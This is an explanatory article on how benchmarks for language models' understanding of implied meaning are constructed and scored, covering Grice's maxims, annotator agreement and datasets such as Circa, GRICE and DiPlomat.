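# Testing whether language models understand implied meaning in conversation: how the datasets are built and what they show

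## Implied meaning, and what a test of it needs

A driver standing beside a broken-down car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." Neither has said that the garage is open or has petrol, but the driver will walk there expecting both. The example comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) introduced the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without stating it. The idea became central to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context shapes what people mean. Researchers now test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, can draw the same inferences from a written conversation.

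On a literal reading, the passer-by's words give only the location of a garage. The driver infers more by reasoning roughly as follows. I have just said that I need petrol, and this person seems to be trying to help. A garage is no help to me unless it is open and sells petrol. His remark would be beside the point unless he thought that this garage was, or at least might be, open and selling petrol. He knows that I can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop me. So he wants me to conclude that I can probably get petrol there.

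The inference depends on the meaning of the words, the situation, some general knowledge about garages, and the expectation that the other person is cooperating. Both people must also assume that they share all this. A model in a written test is given only the words and any description of the scene that the test includes, so its information about garages has to come from its training.

Few people would notice themselves going through these steps. In *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, Blome-Tillmann stresses that Grice offered a rational reconstruction, and that the mental process may be quite different. Likewise, a correct answer from a model shows that it reached the conclusion but doesn't show how it got there.

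An implicature differs from an entailment, which is a statement that must be true whenever the original sentence is true. "The prime minister was assassinated" entails that the prime minister is dead. "There is a garage round the corner" implies that the garage is open but does not entail it, since the sentence is still true when the garage is closed. A passer-by who tells a driver this, knowing the garage is closed, misleads the driver without saying anything false. In rare cases, the same meaning is both implied and entailed. If a form asks whether someone or her spouse is 65 or older or blind, her reply "I am 67" both implies and entails a yes.

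### The cooperative principle and its maxims

Grice explained implicatures with what he called the cooperative principle, which holds that people in a conversation contribute what its shared purpose requires at that point. He sorted the principle's more specific maxims into four groups.

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
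- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

He meant these to describe what people expect of any joint activity, not to serve as rules of etiquette. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

The passer-by breaks no maxim, provided that he thinks the garage may be open. In other cases a speaker does break one. A liar breaks the maxim of quality and hopes the listener won't notice. A speaker who flouts a maxim breaks it so openly that the listener has to look for another meaning. Grice's example is a teacher's reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, in which the teacher praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher obviously knows more than that and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at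 philosophy. A speaker may also give less information than the listener needs because he doesn't have it. If a friend who is planning a route asks where somebody lives, and the speaker answers "Somewhere in the South of France", he implies that he does not know the town, since a more exact answer would have been a guess.

Irony usually flouts quality. If a man says that a friend who betrayed his secret to a business rival is "a fine friend", listeners who know about the betrayal understand the opposite. Scalar implicature depends on quantity. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, because a speaker who knew that all did would normally have said so. In an indirect speech act, a speaker performs one act by performing another. *Indirect speech acts* (Searle, 1979) gives the example "I want you to do it", which is a statement about the speaker's wishes but mainly a request. "Can you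 open the window?" works similarly.

### Taking an implicature back

A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradiction. The passer-by could have added, "but it's closed at this time of day", and the driver would have found the remark unhelpful but coherent. Withdrawing an entailment produces a contradiction, as in "John is a bachelor, but he is married". Philosophers call this property of implicatures cancellability and use it to distinguish them from entailments. Context can also cancel an implicature, without an added clause, if it makes clear that the speaker does not intend it.

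However, adding a denial does not always cancel an implied meaning. Blome-Tillmann (2008), in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*, discusses a case from the philosopher Matthew Weiner. Alice is sprawled across two seats of a crowded train. Sarah, who is standing, says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room. If Sarah then adds that she doesn't mean Alice should move, she is just curious, the hint remains and becomes ruder. Blome-Tillmann accepts the counterexample and weakens the principle, so that a speaker need only be able to cancel the implicature in some context, not in every one. A dataset that tests models on withdrawn meanings, such as ImplicatureX, therefore needs a check that adding "but I don't mean that" to a sentence has really removed the implied meaning.

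### The parts of a test

The designer of a test may write its dialogues, which gives constructed items, or take them from films, broadcasts or records of naturally occurring dialogue, meaning conversations that people held for their own reasons. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 57 papers on pragmatics datasets and found that some teams collect text and then have people label it. Others start from linguistic theory, for instance from the word pair "some" and "all", and build sentences whose design determines the label. Items built this way leave little dispute about the answers, but they cover only what the theory already describes. English dominates under both methods, and only 11 of the 57 resources include another language.

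Each item needs a gold answer, the answer that the dataset counts as correct, but nobody can look up an implied meaning. In one of Grice's examples, a man says of a friend who works in a bank that "he hasn't been to prison yet". He may mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that the friend's colleagues are treacherous. Grice allowed that an implicature may be an open list of such explanations. His critics go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry points out that the reasoning from "some athletes smoke" to "not all do" would lead equally well to "it is not the case that several do", which hardly any speaker would mean. If the maxims do not pick out a single meaning, people have to choose the gold answer.

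Those people may be experts or crowd workers. In crowdsourcing, researchers split the labelling into small jobs, post them on an online marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and pay many people a little each. Suppose five workers read the petrol exchange. Four decide that the passer-by thinks the garage is open, and one decides that he is changing the subject. A researcher who goes by the majority records the first reading as gold, and unless she also publishes the votes, nobody else can see that one worker disagreed. Some projects also ask annotators for a rationale, a written explanation of what the turn means or why they chose their label.

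The designer must also settle what the model has to do, and the choice affects how much a good score is worth. The petrol exchange could serve for at least four tasks:

- The model identifies the pragmatic turn, the one whose intended meaning differs from its literal reading.
- It picks the meaning from a list in which the gold answer stands beside distractors, wrong options such as "the passer-by wants a lift".
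- It answers a question, for example whether the passer-by thinks the driver can get petrol nearby.
- It writes the driver's next line.

Multiple choice is easy to mark, but it shows the model the right reading, which the model may pick just by ruling out implausible distractors. Writing a reply is closer to what people do in conversation, but it is much harder to mark. Ma and colleagues note that researchers often score generated text with automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words it shares with a reference answer. "Thanks, I'll walk over" and "Great, is it far?" are both sensible replies to the passer-by, but they share no words.

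### Reading a score

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold answer, so 14 right out of 20 is 70%. Whether 70% is good depends on what a model could score without understanding anything. The chance level, which is the average score from random guessing, is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

Chance can be far too low a standard for judging a model. If 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions have the gold answer "yes", a coin toss scores about 50%, but a program that always answers "yes" scores 80%. This 80% is the constant-answer baseline. A model with 78% accuracy on this test is well above chance but still below that baseline.

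One remedy is to score each possible answer separately and average the results. Many classification studies use F1, which combines precision (how many of the items given a label should have it) with recall (how many of the items that should have the label were given it), calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The program that always prints "yes" has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 on "yes", so its F1 is 0.89. Its F1 on "no" is 0. The average, about 0.44, reflects the program's lack of understanding much better.

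The human baseline, the score people get on the same items, is at the other end of the scale. A model that scores 78% on the test above is close to human performance if people score 82%, but far below it if they score 98%. People lose marks because they are careless, an item is ambiguous, or the gold answer is wrong, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Agreement between annotators

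Researchers check annotators against one another because there is no answer key. In *Inter-annotator Agreement*, Artstein (2017) says that several people should label the same material independently, using written guidelines. If the annotators discuss cases while labeling, their agreement no longer shows that the guidelines are clear.

The simplest measure is the percentage of items that receive the same label from both annotators, but some of that agreement is luck. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case with two annotators who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and both choose "request" for 50, so they agree on 70%. Overall, one of them uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%. Had they handed out labels at those rates without reading anything,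 they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the items. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually filled:

κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Computational linguists commonly treat values above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes accept somewhat lower ones.

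The correction for chance matters most when one label is rare, as "pragmatic turn" may well be in ordinary talk. If both annotators call 95% of turns literal, they would agree on 90.5% of turns by chance. Observed agreement of 94% gives a kappa of only about 0.37. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a 2017 paper, treats this as a paradox of the measure. Because a low kappa can come from a rare label as well as from careless annotators, it helps to see the raw percentage beside it.

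A high agreement figure can also mislead. In an invented example from Artstein, two annotators look for offers among 100 questions and 100 statements. "Would you like some tea?" may be a plain question or an offer. On a chance-corrected measure closely related to kappa, their agreement is a respectable 0.70 over all 200 sentences, but only 0.06 on the questions alone and 0.19 on the statements alone. The annotators can tell questions from statements but hardly agree on which sentences are offers. Even real agreement does not make a label correct, since two people can share the same prejudice.

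### Why several turns matter

Most of Grice's dialogues are two lines long, which is often too little context to tell what a speaker means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she says, "I have to work." She means that she is not going. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same words would have meant that she was going to work. In a longer conversation, the question that determines what a reply means may come many turns earlier, with other topics in between.

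Irony is especially easy to miss in writing. Suppose a truck driver stuck in a blizzard tells his dispatcher in sunny Denver that "the weather's lovely". On the telephone, the dispatcher might recognize the irony from the driver's tone. A transcript doesn't record tone, so unless someone mentioned the snow earlier, neither a person nor a model has much reason to take the remark as ironic.

Later remarks can also change what a speaker implies. Barb's "I have to work" implies that she is not going to the party, but if she adds, "But I might be able to leave early", the correct answer changes to "she might go". A test built on longer dialogues therefore has to specify the point at which the model must interpret her.

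## Earlier tests: indirect yes-or-no replies and dialogues generated from a grammar

The simplest test of implicature pairs a yes-or-no question with a reply that contains neither "yes" nor "no", and the reader has to work out which one the reply means. People answer this way fairly often. In *I'd rather just go to bed*, Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020) cite older studies in which 13% of replies were indirect in face-to-face and telephone conversations, and 27% were indirect when one person was directing another around a map.

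### Replies from exams and film scripts

George and Mamidi (2019), in *Conversational implicatures in English dialogue*, first tried to crowdsource yes-or-no questions with indirect answers. One worker would read a situation, such as a television that has been on for a long time, and write a yes-or-no question about it. A second worker would write an indirect answer, then repeat it with an explicit "yes" or "no", which would serve as the gold answer. But workers might imagine the situation differently, and some replies, such as "I don't know", implied nothing useful.

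They turned instead to existing dialogue. About 500 exchanges came from practice material for the listening section of TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, which often asks what a speaker implies. About 500 more came from film scripts, mostly for animated films because the language is simple. They took each question in the scripts with the sentence after it and threw out replies containing "yes", "no" or a variant. They then checked the rest by hand and wrote down what each reply implied. They also added some idioms and metaphors from the web and made up further exchanges in the same style. They suggest comparing several annotators' versions to check the labels, but report no agreement figure.

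The collection, which later papers also call LUDWIG, has 1,001 examples. Screenwriters and examiners wrote most of the lines, and the examiners wanted theirs to have one right answer, although the collection is sometimes described as naturally occurring.

### The yes/no test

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, turned 718 of these examples into a test, with 600 items for scoring and 118 for use as samples in prompts. They wrapped each exchange in a sentence that ends by stating what the reply means. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday, he responds "I have to work", and the sentence closes with "which means no". They then made a second version ending in "yes". A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the two versions differ only in the last word, so the model passes the item if

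p(no | exchange) > p(yes | exchange)

The model only has to give "no" a higher probability than "yes". For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, whose probabilities were not available, the researchers asked for a written "yes" or "no". They used six wordings of the prompt and averaged the results.

In one item, somebody asks, "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" and is told, "You can't rely on it." The gold answer is yes, because a cooperative speaker would have said if there were no bus, and only a bus that exists can be unreliable. But the reply sounds negative, and GPT-4 got the item wrong in all six wordings, even after seeing five sample items. It got five of the six right when the samples included written-out reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). A traveller with a train to catch might still take the reply as advice to find a taxi, which is closer to a no.

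The table gives the share of correct answers with no sample items and with five.

| Model | Further training after learning to predict text | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere, 52 billion parameters | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion parameters | A new instruction for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
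| text-davinci-003 | A new instruction for each example | 71.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 | A new instruction for each example | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| People (average) | | 86.2% | |

A program that always gave the more common answer would probably score about 53%. Two sizes of BlenderBot scored 46.6% and 53.4%, which add up to 100%, as they would if one always preferred "yes" and the other always preferred "no". Several models in the table therefore score barely above this baseline.

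Ruis and colleagues attribute the better scores to instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions), specifically the kind that uses a new instruction for each example. Training on conversations alone did not help. The best evidence comes from two Cohere models, one of which is a tuned version of the other. With five samples, the tuned model scores 10 points higher. The researchers could not isolate the cause because the companies kept most details of their training secret. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 open models on 38 datasets covering pragmatics and reasoning about other people's minds. Fine-tuned models again did better than base models, but model size had a larger effect.

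Some of the improvement had little to do with implicature. Cohere-command rose from 60.2% to 72.8% after a single sample item, and to 72.0% when that item had a random label, so the sample mainly showed the model what form of answer to give. The form of the question also mattered. A model that understood the reply should have been able to pick the coherent sentence when shown both versions. When the researchers asked text-davinci-002 to do this, its score with five samples fell from 80.5% to between 61% and 68%.

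Both people and models did worse when the implied meaning depended on the situation. "Some", in reply to "You know all these people?", means "not all" almost anywhere, but "I've gotta get up early" is a refusal only in reply to something like an offer of a drink. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 90% on items of the first kind and 72% on items of the second, while people scored 92% and 83%.

### Human scores and wrong gold answers

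Twenty native English speakers took the test, five for each quarter of the items. Individual scores ranged from 82% to 92%, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.72. The paper gives the best human performance as both 92%, the highest individual score, and 89.8%, the average of the highest scores from the four quarters.

People lost some marks because the gold answers were wrong. On 30 of the 600 items, at most one of the five readers agreed with the gold answer, and Ruis and colleagues judged 18 of these to be labelling errors. In one, the reply to "Are you busy?" is "I'm drowning in work", and the gold answer is no. On 70 items, most of the five readers disagreed with the gold answer. A model that always gave the majority's answer would therefore score 530 out of 600, or 88.3%, and a model could score much higher only by matching labels that most readers rejected.

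BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes an earlier version of the test that used the same source but dropped examples its contributors found ambiguous. The people in Ruis and colleagues' study scored 92.8% on the items that the two versions share and 71.9% on the 189 that BIG-bench had left out. Ruis and colleagues kept these items because people often agree on what an ambiguous reply means. For example, all five readers took "Is this supposed to be some kind of a joke?" as a refusal to lend a hundred dollars. However, keeping the ambiguous items means that genuine ambiguity and labelling errors also affect the scores.

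### Where the yes/no test stands now

The scores above are out of date. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 had already reached 86.5%, level with the human average. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) reuses all 718 items as the "brief" set of a larger test in English and Chinese. Gemini-3.5-Flash answers 85.8% of them correctly in English and 88.9% in a Chinese adaptation.

The brief set has no new human score, but the English result is within half a point of the human average on 600 of the same items. The result also understates what current models can do, because Cao and colleagues used Flash models, the faster, cheaper ones in Google's range, and switched off or minimized their built-in reasoning. If the old labelling errors remain in the set, a model that understands more could not score much above 86%.

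The other seven models did much worse, and the average for all eight was 70.4% in English. Surprisingly, Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B, with 70 billion (75.1% against 64.9%), although Llama did better on the English items written specially for the benchmark. Perhaps the yes/no format still affects some models more than others, as it did in 2022. Asking the models to reason step by step raised scores on the brief set by 4.5 points on average across both languages.

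### Circa: answers that can also mean "it depends"

Louis and colleagues built Circa partly to include the many replies that are neither a yes nor a no. It pairs 3,431 different questions with up to ten indirect answers each, for a total of 34,268 pairs. They began with ten everyday situations, such as two colleagues leaving work on a Friday or a friend planning to buy a flat in New York. A hundred crowd workers each wrote five yes-or-no questions for each situation. Asking for five at once produced more interesting questions, because workers usually wrote the obvious ones first.

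Ten people from a different group then answered each question without using "yes", "no" or similar words. Louis and colleagues did not tell them which meaning to convey, because they worried that, say, a meat-eater who had to pose as a vegetarian would get the facts wrong or rush. They also wanted a realistic mix of meanings. All ten people who were asked "Ready for the weekend?" gave answers that meant yes.

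A third group read each exchange and judged how the person asking would understand the answer. They had eight choices:

- yes
- probably yes, or sometimes yes
- yes, subject to some conditions
- no
- probably no
- in the middle, neither yes nor no
- not sure how the person asking would take it
- other

The gold answer is the label that at least three of five annotators chose. Nobody asked the writers what they meant, so the label reflects only how the annotators understood the reply.

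The majority label was yes for about 42% of the pairs, no for 32% and conditional yes for 7.5%, as when someone answers "Do you enjoy drum solos?" with "When someone's a master". No label had a majority for 8% of the pairs. Annotators often confused the "probably" labels with the definite ones, so Louis and colleagues also merged those and combined "not sure" with "in the middle". Merging raised Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, from 0.61 to 0.76. All five annotators agreed on 49% of pairs before merging and on 71% after.

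The researchers trained BERT, a small language model that Google had released in 2018, to predict the merged labels. Always answering "yes" scored 49.3%. BERT scored 56.0% when given only the question, 81.7% when given only the answer, and 87.8% when given both, so much of the task is recognizing phrases. The most common answer meaning yes, "I would love to", is easy to understand without the question. Conditional answers, such as "If the weather is nice", were especially easy to recognize from their wording. BERT's F1 on them was 89 without the question and 90 with it.

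Other items need both lines. In one, the question is "Is there something you absolutely won't eat?" and the answer is "I really dislike bananas." The answer sounds negative by itself, and the version of BERT that saw only the answer chose "no". But naming a disliked food implies "yes" to this question, and BERT chose "yes" when it saw both lines.

BERT did worst on replies whose implied meaning was least definite. For example, a person asked whether she has ever bought a romance novel says, "I prefer to read horror books." The annotators chose "probably no", since a horror reader may have bought a romance at some point, but the best model chose "no". With the unmerged labels, that model's F1 was about 90 on "yes" and only 18 on "probably no". Its accuracy on the merged labels was 88.2%, but fell to 81.9% on the hardest situation when the training data excluded it.

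These experiments excluded pairs that had no majority label or were marked "other" or "not sure", so the scores cover only replies that people largely agreed on. The results include no human baseline. Annotators saw a line describing the situation, but the models received only the question and answer.

### What two lines leave out

A two-line item includes the question that a reply depends on, but none of the earlier conversation. In one item, the question is "You don't remember them?" and the reply is "Leave me alone!" The gold answer is yes, but at most one of the five readers chose it. The original scene would probably have shown whether the speaker remembered. Without it, the reader doesn't know who "they" are or why the speaker is upset, and even a plain "yes" to a negative question can be ambiguous. George and Mamidi kept only the line immediately before the reply, for simplicity, and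 planned to add more context later.

The format also makes it clear that there is something to infer, so the model doesn't need to notice an implicature among ordinary remarks. The speaker has no later turn in which to take the implied meaning back. And a yes or no can be a small part of what a reply conveys. In an example from Ruis and colleagues, Esther asks to borrow a stapler and Juan answers, "Here's the key to my office." He implies that she may use the stapler, that it is in his office, and that the office is locked. A yes/no test would score only the first of these implications.

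### GRICE: dialogues from a grammar

For *GRICE*, Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2021) wanted longer conversations whose implied meanings were known for certain, so they generated them with a program. The program first places objects such as apples in rooms, sets how many there are and who put them there, and gives each character a location.

The program then builds each turn by working down a tree of choices. At some branches it includes every part, such as the question and answer that make up a turn. At others it picks one option, such as asking where something is or how many there are. At the bottom it fills in a sentence template with names from the world. What the characters have already said limits what can come next. To add variety, the program swaps in synonyms, replaces names with pronouns, and shortens follow-up questions to forms like "What about the apples?" Because the program has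 the facts and the template, it can also write out the intended meaning without an annotator.

The answers contain five types of implicature:

- Relevance: asked where the apples are, Bob says there is a basket in the kitchen, so they are there.
- Strengthening: asked whether some of the apples are in the kitchen, he says that all of them are.
- Limiting: asked whether all of them are there, he says that some are, so not all.
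- Ignorance: asked where Jack is, he names two rooms, so he doesn't know which.
- Close-but: asked whether he put the apples in the kitchen, he says he was in the living room, so he did not.

The strengthening type is a doubtful example of implied meaning. Bob could not take back "All of them are there" without contradicting himself, so the meaning is entailed. This type makes up more than a fifth of the replies in the training data.

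GRICE has two tasks. In the first, the model picks the explicit meaning of a reply from four options, and in the second, it answers a question about the conversation in one word. Suppose Alice asks where the oranges are, and Bob says they may be in the kitchen or the patio. She then asks about the apples, and he replies, "Jack put them in the kitchen and went to the bedroom." The correct answer to the first task is that Jack put the apples in the kitchen and then went to the bedroom. The model has to work out that "them" means the apples and that Bob is telling the events in order. One wrong option reverses the order, another has Jack moving the oranges, and a third puts the apples in the bedroom. A question in the second task might be whether Bob knows where the oranges are. The answer is no, because if he knew, he would have named one room.

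The researchers trained several models on 6,000 dialogues and tested them on 5,000 more. The best model on the first task was a memory network, which stores each turn and learns which ones to use. It scored 97.3%, compared with 98.5% for people. On the second task, it scored 67.3%, while BERT scored 71.1% and people scored 97.5%. The human scores come from 40 volunteers, 20 for each task, on a sample of 100 dialogues. When the researchers added a component trained to write out the implied meanings first, the memory network's score on the second task rose to 73.1%.

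A program with a few templates produces regular patterns, which a model can learn without understanding what the speakers mean. The results are consistent with this, since a model that had recovered what Bob meant in 97% of cases should not miss a third of the questions about it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models had fitted the narrow range of sentences in the first task. The comparison isn't perfect, because choosing among four options is easier than producing a word, but people found the two tasks about equally easy.

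They defend generated dialogue by arguing that its unnatural features have nothing to do with implicature. They also argue that real conversations contain few implicatures per excerpt and need experts to label them, which introduces errors. The labelling errors in the film and exam items support this second argument. The claim that the unnatural features are irrelevant is weaker, because understanding what somebody means involves asking why they said it, and Bob has no reasons for what he says. In one sample dialogue, he and Alice are discussing apples in the dining room when he mentions that he was in the kitchen. She asks, "Are all the oranges there?", and in the gold answer "there" means the kitchen. A human listener might well have asked which room she meant.

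## DiPlomat: how radio interviews were turned into a test

The GRICE team had argued against using real conversations, but two of its members, Zilong Zheng and Song-Chun Zhu, later used them in *DiPlomat* (Li, Zhu and Zheng, 2023). *DiPlomat* criticizes GRICE for its conspicuous patterns and lack of variety, and takes its own dialogues from American radio, with labels from hired crowd workers. The dataset has 4,177 short excerpts and 6,494 rationales. A model has to find the pragmatic turns, choose a rationale for each, and answer questions about the excerpts.

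In one published excerpt from an interview about vaccines, one speaker asks how technology has changed the way they are made, and the other replies, "Yes, the technology has improved by leaps and bounds."

### The interviews

DiPlomat's transcripts come from *Interview* (Majumder, Li and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 105,848 conversations from seven programmes that National Public Radio (NPR) broadcast between 1999 and 2019. DiPlomat uses only the 23,714 conversations in which a host talks to a single guest. These average 19 turns and about 900 words.

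Like most of the pragmatics resources that Ma and colleagues surveyed, DiPlomat builds on an existing dataset, in this case one of radio interviews. The interviews provided a large supply of naturally occurring dialogue, although the speakers were performing for an audience. Majumder and colleagues point out that broadcast interviews differ from spontaneous conversation in language and purpose. Hosts ask five times as many questions as guests, and guests use twice as many words per turn.

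The radio setting probably affects how much the speakers leave unsaid. A guest who wants a national audience to follow has a reason to explain things fully, and can't rely on private knowledge as friends do. But some guests want to avoid saying certain things. Two expert annotators judged 29.5% of 1,000 sampled host questions to be combative.

### Automatic selection

The interviews contain about 455,000 turns, too many to pay people to read, so Li and colleagues split them into single utterances and used programs to look for likely cases of implied meaning.

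Some of the programs only matched strings of text. One searched for idioms from an existing list. Another looked for pairs of words such as "some" and "all" in neighbouring turns, which may signal a scalar implicature. A third looked for consecutive question marks to find people who answer a question with another question whose answer is obvious, such as "Is the Pope Catholic?"

Sarcasm, hyperbole (deliberate exaggeration) and puns have no fixed wording, so the researchers trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) for each one. They did this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on labelled examples. For metaphors, they used a classifier that another team had built.

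"Leaps and bounds" is an idiom, so the idiom search probably found the vaccine excerpt, although the paper does not record which program selected each dialogue.

The classifiers were trained on texts very unlike radio talk. The sarcasm examples came from *News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection* (Misra, 2022), a set of 28,619 headlines. Just under half are from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the rest are from the news site HuffPost. Misra preferred headlines to tweets partly because a headline makes sense by itself, whereas a sarcastic tweet is often a reply to another tweet. Sarcasm in conversation is usually a reply to something too, which makes it unlike the sarcasm in these headlines.

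The pun classifier had a similar problem. Its training data came from *ColBERT* (Annamoradnejad and Zoghi, 2020), which combined 100,000 Reddit jokes with 100,000 HuffPost headlines. The labels separate humorous texts from serious ones but don't mark puns. The texts average 13 words, while a turn in DiPlomat averages 43. A classifier trained on this material might flag a remark as a joke just because it doesn't sound like a headline. Li and colleagues report no accuracy figures for any of their classifiers on radio talk.

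These weaknesses matter less than they might, because the programs only selected which conversations people would read. The workers could mark any turn, including those that a search for idioms or jokes would miss. In one excerpt, a speaker describes a baseball pitcher who threw so fast that he ripped a man's ear off. The published rationale is for a simple expression of agreement, which the worker took to convey amazement.

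Still, workers never saw conversations that triggered none of the programs. "There is a garage round the corner" contains no idiom, exaggeration or joke. Plain remarks like this, which imply something only because of the situation, are probably rarer in DiPlomat than in the original interviews, and colourful phrases more common. The paper's datasheet, which answers standard questions about how the dataset was made, describes the sampling as random, which is hard to reconcile with the use of these programs.

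### Cutting the interviews into excerpts

After the selection, Li and colleagues cut the interviews into shorter pieces. They compared each pair of neighbouring turns using BERTScore, which uses BERT to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. They then applied TextTiling, which places a boundary where the similarity drops, on the assumption that a drop means the speakers have changed the subject.

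The excerpts in the finished dataset average 4.1 turns and about 175 words, roughly a fifth of a full interview. The published vaccine excerpt contains only the question and the reply.

Short excerpts are cheaper to label, but if a guest alludes to something said before the excerpt begins, neither the worker nor the model will see it. The method might also cut between a question and an indirect reply, because the reply can seem to have little to do with the question and the program treats a drop in similarity as a new topic.

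### Marking the pragmatic turns

Two Mechanical Turk workers then read each excerpt, with the speakers labeled only as PersonA and PersonB. The researchers asked the workers to select every turn whose intended meaning differed from its literal meaning, and gave them four classic examples from linguistics. They also asked for a confidence score and a rationale for each selected turn, and kept only responses with a confidence of 4 or higher.

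In the vaccine excerpt, a worker ticked the reply and wrote that the technology "has improved by a large margin".

This step produced 5,869 dialogues. The paper doesn't report how many excerpts the workers read, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common pragmatic turns are on the radio.

Workers had to live in one of seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and Singapore, and have completed at least 1,300 approved tasks. They also needed an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier work according to the main text, or 95% according to the appendix. The researchers checked 30 samples by hand and blocked workers who did poorly. They also blocked a few people who had typed only the letter "a" as their rationale, and deleted their answers.

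Workers earned $0.10 per task. Li and colleagues had ten people try the task, all of whom finished within 45 seconds, and calculated a wage of about $8 an hour. But at an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, an average excerpt takes 44 seconds to read, and workers also had to write a rationale, which averaged 25 words. They probably earned much less than $8 an hour unless they skimmed.

Workers also had a reason to tick as few turns as possible, since each tick required another score and another written rationale. If neither worker ticked a turn, they may have considered it literal, or they may not have wanted to write about it. The turn counts as literal in the dataset either way. Turns that a worker ticked with a confidence below 4 presumably also count as literal, unless the other worker was more confident.

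The paper does not report how often the two workers agreed, either as a percentage or as a kappa. It does report averages of 1.56 rationales and 1.56 pragmatic turns per dialogue. If the two workers had often ticked the same turn, there should be more rationales than turns. Since the figures are equal, either the workers seldom chose the same turn, the researchers kept only one rationale when they did, or the paper uses the two terms loosely. The paper does not describe a rule that both workers had to tick a turn before it counted.

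### Checking the rationales

Next, Li and colleagues turned the rationales into a multiple-choice task that paid $0.05. Each option had a turn number and a rationale. For every genuine rationale, the list also included a distractor, the most similar rationale (by BERTScore) from an unrelated dialogue. Workers had to select all the reasonable options, and the instructions warned them about the distractors. The researchers blocked workers who often chose distractors and rejected their work.

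For the vaccine excerpt, the genuine option is that the technology has improved by a large margin. The distractor might come from an interview about a heatwave in France, in which a guest asks whether a chateau has to fall on your head before you see that the earth is getting hotter. The published rationale is that the speaker is emphasizing how obviously the weather is getting hotter. A worker who has just read about vaccines can reject this option without thinking about implied meaning.

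The check therefore works well for catching careless workers and nonsensical rationales, but less well for deciding whether a turn is pragmatic. Someone who considers "leaps and bounds" plain English would still accept "a large margin" as a reasonable account of it. The workers also saw an interpretation before forming their own, which makes agreement more likely. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) sets a stricter standard, keeping an item only if at least four of five annotators chose the same meaning from a list of plausible ones.

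This step removed 1,692 dialogues, or 29%, and left the final 4,177. The paper doesn't specify how many workers checked each dialogue or how many had to reject a rationale before the researchers dropped it.

### What the finished dataset contains

The average DiPlomat dialogue has 4.1 turns, of which 1.56 are labeled pragmatic, or about 38%. The rate is high because the researchers kept only dialogues with at least one pragmatic turn.

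Li and colleagues also sorted the dialogues into five types, based on the kind of reasoning that leads from the conversation to the rationale. The table lists each type with a published example.

| Type of reasoning | Share | What the speaker says | Rationale, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 48.7% | In a discussion of temporary workers, a speaker recalls an old documentary's line about the people who picked "your Thanksgiving bounty" | We should reflect on how much we rely on temporary workers |
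| Figurative language | 26.6% | Removing fake social media accounts is "a cat-and-mouse game" | The government behind the accounts will keep evading the companies, which will keep looking for them |
| Commonsense | 16.4% | "Does a chateau have to fall on your head" to see that the earth is getting hotter? | The weather is obviously getting hotter |
| External knowledge | 12.9% | Obama and Palin were both in the same Colorado county a couple of days ago | That county could be a key factor in the election |
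| Others | 8.3% | A sick migrant child died in a Border Patrol station, while children who died earlier had gone to hospital first | A hospital could have prevented the death |

The shares add up to 112.9%, so some dialogues must belong to more than one type. Only the first four rows can overlap, because "others" is defined as whatever fits none of them.

The paper doesn't explain who assigned the types or how consistently, and the boundaries between them look uncertain. One of its commonsense examples is a remark about "purplish" states, which readers can understand only if they know that Americans associate red with Republicans and blue with Democrats. That seems to fit the external knowledge type better. The finding that context matters in nearly half of the dialogues is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

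Many of the excerpts are about politics. The words "president" and "world" recur in the pragmatic turns. Li and colleagues call this a slight bias in the main text, but their appendix on limitations describes a considerable focus on political topics. They consider this focus reasonable because politicians often rely on implied meaning to get what they want.

News interviews are also difficult because understanding them often takes knowledge of events, such as the 2008 election campaign, that the excerpt does not explain. A model that understands implicature may still get such an item wrong because it lacks a fact about Colorado, for example. Workers in Singapore or Ireland could have the same trouble. A model may also do well because its training data covered the event, including how it turned out.

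### Paraphrases and implicatures

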